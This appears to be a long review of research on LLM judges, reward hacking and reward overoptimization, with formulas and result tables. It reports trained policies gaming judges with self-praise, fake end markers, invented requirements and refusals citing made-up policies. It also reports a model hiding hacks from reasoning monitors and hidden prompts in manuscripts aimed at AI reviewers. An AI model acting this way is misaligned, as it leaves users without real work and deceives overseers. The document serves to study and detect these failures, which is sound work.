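A grader's accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how well it resists misleading cues. Two reward models in the comparison each judged about 83% of unaltered pairs correctly, but the cues overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. Both were small models built on Llama 3.1 8B, so size can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and better-filtered training data.

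They also conclude that reasoning before a verdict reduces bias. The table supports this for position bias, where Kimi K2 did much worse than the two reasoning models. But Kimi K2 was about as resistant to bias overall as o4-mini, and it was far less swayed by length. Soumik found that asking Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the answers step by step raised its agreement with human preferences by 7.3 percentage points, but gains for some other models were small or uncertain. Agreement with people can also rise without any reduction in bias.

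Lukassen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which writes an explanation, and two judges built from it that output only probabilities. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the original model, and 26 and 27 for the probability-only judges. The larger effect may come from the missing explanation or from the extra training used to make these judges.

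Telling a judge to ignore a cue works only for some cues. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt, a prompt that warned of the specific bias, and a second pass in which the judge reviewed its own verdict for that bias. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias tested | Claude Opus 4.6: ordinary | Warned | Self-review | Gemma 4: ordinary | Warned | Self-review |
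|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Invented authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

A warning helped most with invented authority and did not help with formatting. Self-review helped with everything in the table, but it corrected only 28 of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong when a fake citation was present. The model typically recognised that the citation was fabricated but still called its original verdict unbiased.

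The gains from warnings may not carry over to real use. In the tests of authority, tone and formatting, the wrong answer always carried the cue. A judge that avoided any answer with a citation would have got a perfect score on the authority test, but in real use it would penalise honest authors who cite their sources. Lukassen and colleagues recommend also placing each cue on the better answer, which would expose such overcorrection.

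Stronger graders therefore resist several simple tricks, such as padding and repetition, but well-placed false authority still works on some of them. Some of their other reactions, such as obeying instructions in the text and favoring certain models' prose, as seen in hiring, were impossible or irrelevant for scorers that counted words. Adding a second judge may not help much, because in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, LLMs and probability-only judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

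### Correcting for length and style

Instead of changing the judge, an evaluator can adjust the results afterwards. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model. Developers could climb the ranking by making their models wordier, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

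$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a_m+b\,\Delta+c_x,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer, $a_m$ reflects how good the model is, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $c_x$ adjusts for the instruction. The method then sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the predictions, which estimates how often the model would win with answers of the same length.

As an invented example, suppose $a_m$ is 0.2, $c_x$ is 0 and the extra length adds 0.8. The judge picks this model 73% of the time, but correcting for length lowers the rate to 55%. The same regression can correct for formatting by including counts of headings, bold phrases and list items.

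The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction brings the ranking closer to human preferences. But people may also favour long or well-formatted answers, in which case matching their votes would not remove the bias entirely.

The regression can't separate wins due to length from wins due to what the extra length contains, such as a useful example. If better models tend to write more for good reasons, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. The regression also has to extrapolate when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because there are few comparisons at equal length.

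The method also covers only the features that someone thought to count. A developer who gains nothing from longer answers can try invented citations or a more confident tone, and correcting for each new trick requires a way to measure it. The method adjusts a model's average over many comparisons but doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong, so it is of little use to a student who wants to know whether one essay got a fair mark.

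### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientists have a strong reason to influence their papers' reviewers, some of whom now use LLMs. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors, that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that a July 2025 search found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three listed particular strengths to praise, which might produce a more convincing review than a simple demand for a good one. The count doesn't show whether any of these instructions worked. It also covers only publicly posted manuscripts, so the number of such papers under confidential review could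 be higher.

A conference can check for hidden text as easily as an employer can, and an author would struggle to justify including it. But *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* argues that authors can game AI reviewers by revising only how a paper presents its work, which such a check would not detect. Clearer presentation also helps human readers, so the conference would have to decide how much of the increase in score a clearer paper deserves when its results are unchanged.

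## Training a model against a judge

A model in training gets a score for every answer it writes, whereas someone who edits a paper or résumé to score better with an AI reader rarely finds out exactly how each edit changed the score.

### From a score to a change in the model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this process. The model being trained wrote eight answers to each request, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge was 60% likely to give a 7 and 40% likely to give an 8, the reward was 7.4. An edit could therefore raise the reward even if it was too small to change the judge's most likely score.

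The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares the eight answers with one another. If answer $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} .$$

The algorithm makes the wording of answers with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely. Suppose seven answers score 6.0, and an eighth that also praises itself in its last line scores 6.1. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.6, and it would be the same if that answer had scored 9, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. When answers are otherwise equally good, a judge's slight bias toward self-praise can therefore change the policy as much as a strong one.

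Liu and colleagues repeated this for up to 1,200 rounds, or at least 1.2 million scored answers. In the effort model, people stop faking when the extra effort would match the gain. A policy has no such stopping point, because a false sentence takes no more work to write than a true one. The developer instead has to supply the computing power for the search, and a run with judges that reason before scoring took 64 graphics processors about five days. The algorithm can still only reinforce what the policy has already written, so a trick has to turn up by chance before it can spread.

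Developers can add a cost of their own. The usual choice is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

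Suppose the starting model writes one trick answer, which scores 9, for every million honest answers, which score 7. With $\lambda=1$, the trained model writes about seven tricks per million honest answers, which is still negligible. With $\lambda=0.1$, it writes about 485 tricks for every honest answer. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a rare trick rare, but it makes a rare, excellent answer just as hard to learn.

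### Rising reward and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper by three OpenAI researchers, measured how reward and quality diverge. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Finally, they optimised answers for a small model's score and checked them with the large one. The large model was the reference judge, which is used only to check whether the gains are real and not to reward the policy.

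They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference judge's average score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

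Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain, and both values depend on the kind of optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, and the reference score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the score rises from 0 to a peak of 1 when $n$ is about 150. It drops to 0.66 when the best of 60,000 answers is chosen, even though the small model's score for the chosen answer does not fall as $n$ grows. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

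Researchers call this decline overoptimization. Larger reward models delayed it but did not remove it. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for all sizes and $\beta$ was smaller for larger models, so the reference score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier paper found no explicit formula for the effect of data.

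The two policies tested, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, exploited the reward model to about the same degree. They reached their highest reference scores at almost the same distance from where they started, and the gap between reward and reference score was almost the same. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the reference score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

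Random error alone can't easily explain the decline. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, raising the cut-off still selects better people. Here, pushing for a higher score eventually led to answers that the reference judge, itself only a model of human preferences, rated as worse. The policy must therefore have been producing answers that the small model systematically overrated.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests such methods, using GPT-4's preferences to check the results. The policy's win rate followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

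### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues used the same design to test whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning researchers can read. It scored about 164,000 answers, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its scores.

Non-reasoning judges gave only a score. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning and score, and were then trained with a reward for accurate scoring. They had at most 8 billion parameters because larger ones would have cost too much to run. The researchers trained three small chat models as policies and tracked their scores on 1,000 requests set aside for testing.

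With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned a perfect 9 from the judge they were trained against. Their scores from the reference judge were poor by the end of training, whatever the size of the training judge. With larger training judges, the reference scores peaked higher and declined later, as in the OpenAI study. None of the four KL penalty strengths tested with the largest judge prevented the decline.

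With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, policies again earned almost the maximum reward, but their reference scores also kept rising. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 rounds and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had learned a new strategy. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the reference scores still fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

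The table compares several training judges. Their agreement scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were measured on answers that no policy had optimised for the judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score of policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.85 | Fell |
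| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.86 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen in training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the reference scores of policies trained against the 14B judge collapsed.

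The rubrics were lists of criteria that the reference judge wrote for each request. The 14B judge used them both while learning to score and while training the policies. They raised the agreement of a Qwen3-14B with no training as a judge from 0.42 to 0.61, but they added little to the trained version, and the policies trained against it still earned high rewards while their reference scores fell. A developer who measured only agreement would have concluded that the rubrics were an improvement.

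Liu and colleagues also varied how long the 8B judge reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the version that reasoned least, writing about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words), showed more severe reward hacking than those trained against a version that wrote 200. Policies trained against the full version, which wrote nearly 1,000, had the highest reference scores on average.

### Refusals that cite invented rules

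The researchers read the policies' outputs as well as looking at their reference scores. Using a judge that reasons at length seems to have solved the problem if we consider only the scores.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 4B reasoning judge, replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write essays and offered help with other topics. It then printed a marker suggesting that the response was over, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. Next, it made up a policy that banned essays, advice on habits and 350-word texts, and repeated over many lines that the user had broken it. The reference judge treated the request as forbidden, detected nothing adversarial in the answer and gave it a 9.

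This policy consistently used the same strategy in the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected. Their instructions already told the judge to look for text designed to win a high score and to treat any such answer as very poor. They changed the format, content and structure of the instructions and added rules aimed at this trick, but the reference judge still missed it.

The trick works because the judge can follow an argument. If a rule really forbade the essay, refusing to write it would be right, and a good judge should recognise that. A scorer that counted relevant words could not make this exception, so an invented rule could not trigger it. In the terms used for hiring and lending, the gaming had moved from the answer's visible features to the evaluator's judgement.

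The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The judge here was GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the experiment. The table includes OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, for comparison. "Corrected" scores adjust for style, much as AlpacaEval corrects for length.

| Model | Creative writing, corrected | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, corrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
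|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

On creative writing, a small model that had learned to avoid the task won about 90% of comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 or DeepSeek-R1. It did much worse on the hard prompts, which include mathematics and software engineering. Policies built from the two other chat models did not do as well on the benchmark, so success with one judge doesn't always carry over to another.

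The second row of the table comes from a smaller experiment, in which an 8B reasoning judge compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers that it beat. Because the judge had to compare every pair, training took about six times as long.

This policy did respond to the request, but it also learned to restate the request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which counted against a competitor that had never seen them. The policy also printed false end-of-file markers and repeatedly praised its own work. Correcting for style lowered its scores by 8 to 11 percentage points, but it still ranked second only to o3 on both sets of prompts. The correction can adjust for features such as length and formatting, but it doesn't detect false claims about what the user wanted.

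### Why a second judge's agreement did not show quality

A reference judge can expose gaming only if it makes different mistakes from the judge used in training. The non-reasoning judges had learned to copy the reference judge's scores but not how it reached them, so they probably had many weaknesses that it did not share. As policies exploited those weaknesses, their scores from the reference judge fell.

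The reasoning judges that learned from the reference judge's reasoning seem to have copied its weaknesses too, so a trick that fooled them also fooled the reference judge. The judges trained only on scores also reasoned before scoring, but they had never seen the reference judge's reasoning. The reference judge's scores for policies trained on them fell, which supports this explanation. The same problem arises when one invented project fools several judges, except that here the researchers made the judges alike by training one on the other's reasoning.

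Liu and colleagues describe longer reasoning and access to the reference judge's reasoning as important for training stronger policies. That is true if "stronger" means a higher score from the reference judge, but in the example above, the higher-scoring policy left the user without an essay.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because none of the training judges had learned from GPT-4.1. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share some habits. Or it may be that most LLMs of that generation could be led to accept a false rule or requirement. Scoring the same answers with judges from several developers would help separate these explanations, and human ratings would show how much quality had fallen.

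The researchers found the problem by reading the answers. Counting refusals would also have revealed it, and the policy's arguments could not have changed the count. But someone would have had to suspect refusals first, and the count would not have caught the policy trained on paired comparisons. A few crude measures may therefore be useful alongside a reasoning judge, even if they would be easy to game as rewards.

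These experiments trained small models against judges that are no longer among the best. A newer judge might immediately recognise that the policy was invented, but a stronger model might find a subtler trick. The results don't show how common such tricks are in commercial training, where developers can use many judges and update them during training.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also reveal gaming, but only if training hasn't taught the model to hide its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention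 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Training on human approval

Human readers spotted the invented rules easily, but those answers were written for LLM judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a policy trains against a reward model that has learned from people's ratings or comparisons. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the policy can earn reward by writing more of them.

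*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing short programs. People judged whether the answers were correct, typically within three to ten minutes. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval separately from correctness. They found that RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

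For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward given only for right answers to questions or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the policy explained its answer, and poor explanations often left people unsure whether to believe a right answer. A developer who relied on approval alone could therefore have rejected the more accurate model.

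Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's code, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But if the bugs made the reward unusually easy to exploit, the figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are not a good guide to what properly run RLHF does. The comparison with a reward for correctness may exaggerate the difference for the same reason.

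*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence from models' language. After RLHF, over 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the same benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

The increases were smaller on a second benchmark, about political neutrality. Weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and the two other kinds by about 4% each. These counts suggest that satisfaction ratings can improve while answers become less informative, and that a developer who uses such ratings as a reward also needs a measure of accuracy that the raters' impressions can't affect. The counts can't replace the false positive rates that Chandna and colleagues question, because a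 vague sentence doesn't necessarily leave a reader with a false belief.

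## Rubrics and overall judgement: what each leaves open

The judges in the previous section mostly gave each answer one overall score. Developers can instead have an LLM grader, often called a verifier in this role, decide which of a rubric's weighted criteria the answer meets. The verifier answers narrow questions, such as whether the text mentions a certain symptom, so an invented policy or a line of self-praise should have less effect on it. Rubrics did not prevent the decline when Liu and colleagues gave them to a non-reasoning judge, but that judge still produced a single overall score.

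### From a checklist to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault.

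Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old with a fever. An invented rubric gives 4 points for telling the parent to get urgent medical help, 3 for advice on feeding, and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. It also weights recommending aspirin at −1, which is scored as 1 point for avoiding it. An answer that only tells the parent to get urgent help earns 5 of the 10 possible points, a reward of 0.5. An answer that covers feeding and taking a temperature but never mentions urgent help gets 0.6, because the points for less important advice more than make up for omitting the most important.

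Grading with the rubric can go wrong in two other ways. A lenient verifier might mistakenly give the 4 points to "See a doctor if you are worried." An answer that meets every criterion but also recommends an ice bath gets the full reward even from a perfect verifier, because the rubric doesn't list ice baths as a fault.

### A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds

To separate these two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. gpt-oss-120b is the same model that accepted invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

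A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was the reference judge. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. On a separate set of answers, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders in other studies agree with one another.

Every 25 rounds, the researchers looked at which criteria the training verifier had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

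| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The measure is strict in one respect, because a single panel member can keep a criterion from counting as exploited. But it also includes new criteria that a noisy verifier credits by mistake, which will happen even if the policy isn't exploiting anything, so the rise in the measure is better evidence of gaming than its level.

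Part of the rise in exploitation may also reflect real improvement running out, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the remaining new credit. With the weak verifier in medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 rounds, then fell to 0.36 by round 450, while the training reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the same policy lost a quarter of its gain after round 200, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain. With the weak verifier, exploitation rose about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the one with 7 billion.

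The weak verifier gave about seven times as much mistaken credit as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of the 53,447 cases from all four runs, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, although the verifier's instructions were to require all of them. In 34.6%, the verifier inferred something the answer didn't state. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed between subjects or during training.

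This is evidence against the idea that gaming moved from one kind of verifier mistake to another. If a better verifier had only pushed the policy towards different weaknesses, the mix of mistakes should have changed, and the total should not have fallen so far. However, a language model sorted the cases from descriptions that deliberately left out the subject matter, so a shift from, say, false credit for symptoms to false credit for disclaimers would not show up. The count also can't include any trick that fooled the panel as well as the verifier.

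Running three large models as a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a check that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as useful training proceeds. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak verifier the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this check to decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it treats answers written to the rubric as the target.

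### What a correct verifier still rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the original model. When the panel judged pairs of answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

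| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in the disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and as answers made more claims, they also made more false ones.

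Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could be wrong, misleading or bloated. But the evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding faults. They also ran each configuration only once.

Training with the stronger verifier did not make the policy exploit these gaps more. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weak verifier and by about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Better verification therefore reduced both the mistaken credit and the loss of quality, but some loss remained.

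The judges without a rubric were still given some criteria. Their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and instructed them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for judging medical answers, but they directed the judges to the faults that the training rubrics had neglected.

More importantly, no policy had been trained against these judges. The policy was trained on a different evaluator, so the judges could still see that its answers had become bloated and less accurate. If their overall rating had been the reward, training would have pushed the policy toward weaknesses in that rating instead, as it did in Liu and colleagues' work. The judges' success here doesn't show that they would stay reliable if a policy were trained against them.

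### Training on an overall score for the same criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, because it trains policies on different ways of scoring the same checklist. In the usual version, a judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted sum of the results. In the holistic version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one score. A third version sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

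The study measures two outcomes on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. The judge for both was an LLM that had not supplied the training reward. The results are for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

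| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The overall score was better than the sum on both measures, but it recovered only 38% of the appropriateness the sum had lost. The last row shows ProRubric, the study's own method, which also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric did no better here than the overall score.

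Training brought some benefit, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed criteria required. But it could also make answers seriously worse. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on the sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

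The researchers could detect the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under the grouped version, naming an item no longer raised the reward. That version resembles the hiring rule that credited a keyword only if the work history supported it.

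Grouping has its own drawback. If all four criteria in the fever example had to hold, an answer without the urgent advice would earn nothing, but so would an answer that gave only that advice. When the study put all the criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that the algorithm compared, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage was lower.

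Several simpler remedies failed. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on weighted sums suggests that different weights might still have worked.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to adding the criteria up. The two explanations are compatible. In medicine, changing only how the judge combined the criteria recovered 32% to 38% of the loss, so the method matters, but most of the loss remained. In science, neither the overall score nor the unchanged groups recovered more than 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the ordinary sum, and the researchers don't know why.

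The study also shows how much an overall verdict can depend on the judge. Without seeing a rubric, two LLMs compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the policy trained on the sum. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. A developer who consulted only one of them about the science answers could have confidently chosen either model, depending on the judge.

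### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a known bias to the reward. They model a judge's score as

$$J=\text{quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}.$$

An ordinary LLM judge scored the quality of each answer against its rubric. A second judge checked for one feature, and answers that had it got a bonus of 0.5. The four features tested were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two tasks, answering medical questions and following instructions.

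The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares good and poor answers from the first 60 rounds. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Round when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
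| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies generally began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the useful parts of those answers, so it becomes common before the policy has learned to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly. If it holds, the biases that policies exploit soonest may also be the hardest to notice, because at first they favour the same answers that good judgement would. Self-praise began late enough that a developer who tested a judge for 400 rounds would have found no sign of it.

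Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 rounds. The exception was the rigid format. When asked to use it, the untrained model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread. This suggests that a feature is harder to exploit when the policy can't reliably produce it, though that protection would probably weaken with a more capable policy.

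Exploitation also affected what the models could do. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised the score to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Scores on Arena-Hard often changed little, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the decline.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an LLM agent could find the start of exploitation from the training records. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The best version, which compared early answers with late ones, detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the start was off by an average of 20 rounds. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one strong bias to find, whereas an ordinary judge may have many weaker ones.

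### Testing rubrics before using them

Hiring experts to write a rubric for every training question is too expensive, so developers often have an LLM write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests such rubrics on 169 tasks where the supplied documents can't support the requested answer, and an honest reply has to explain why.

One task requires a single, definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. One LLM-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for a probability of 0.0%, treating the absence of trials as evidence of no effect. A second LLM, instructed to get the highest score it could, gave that figure and received 100 points, compared with 36 for the honest answer.

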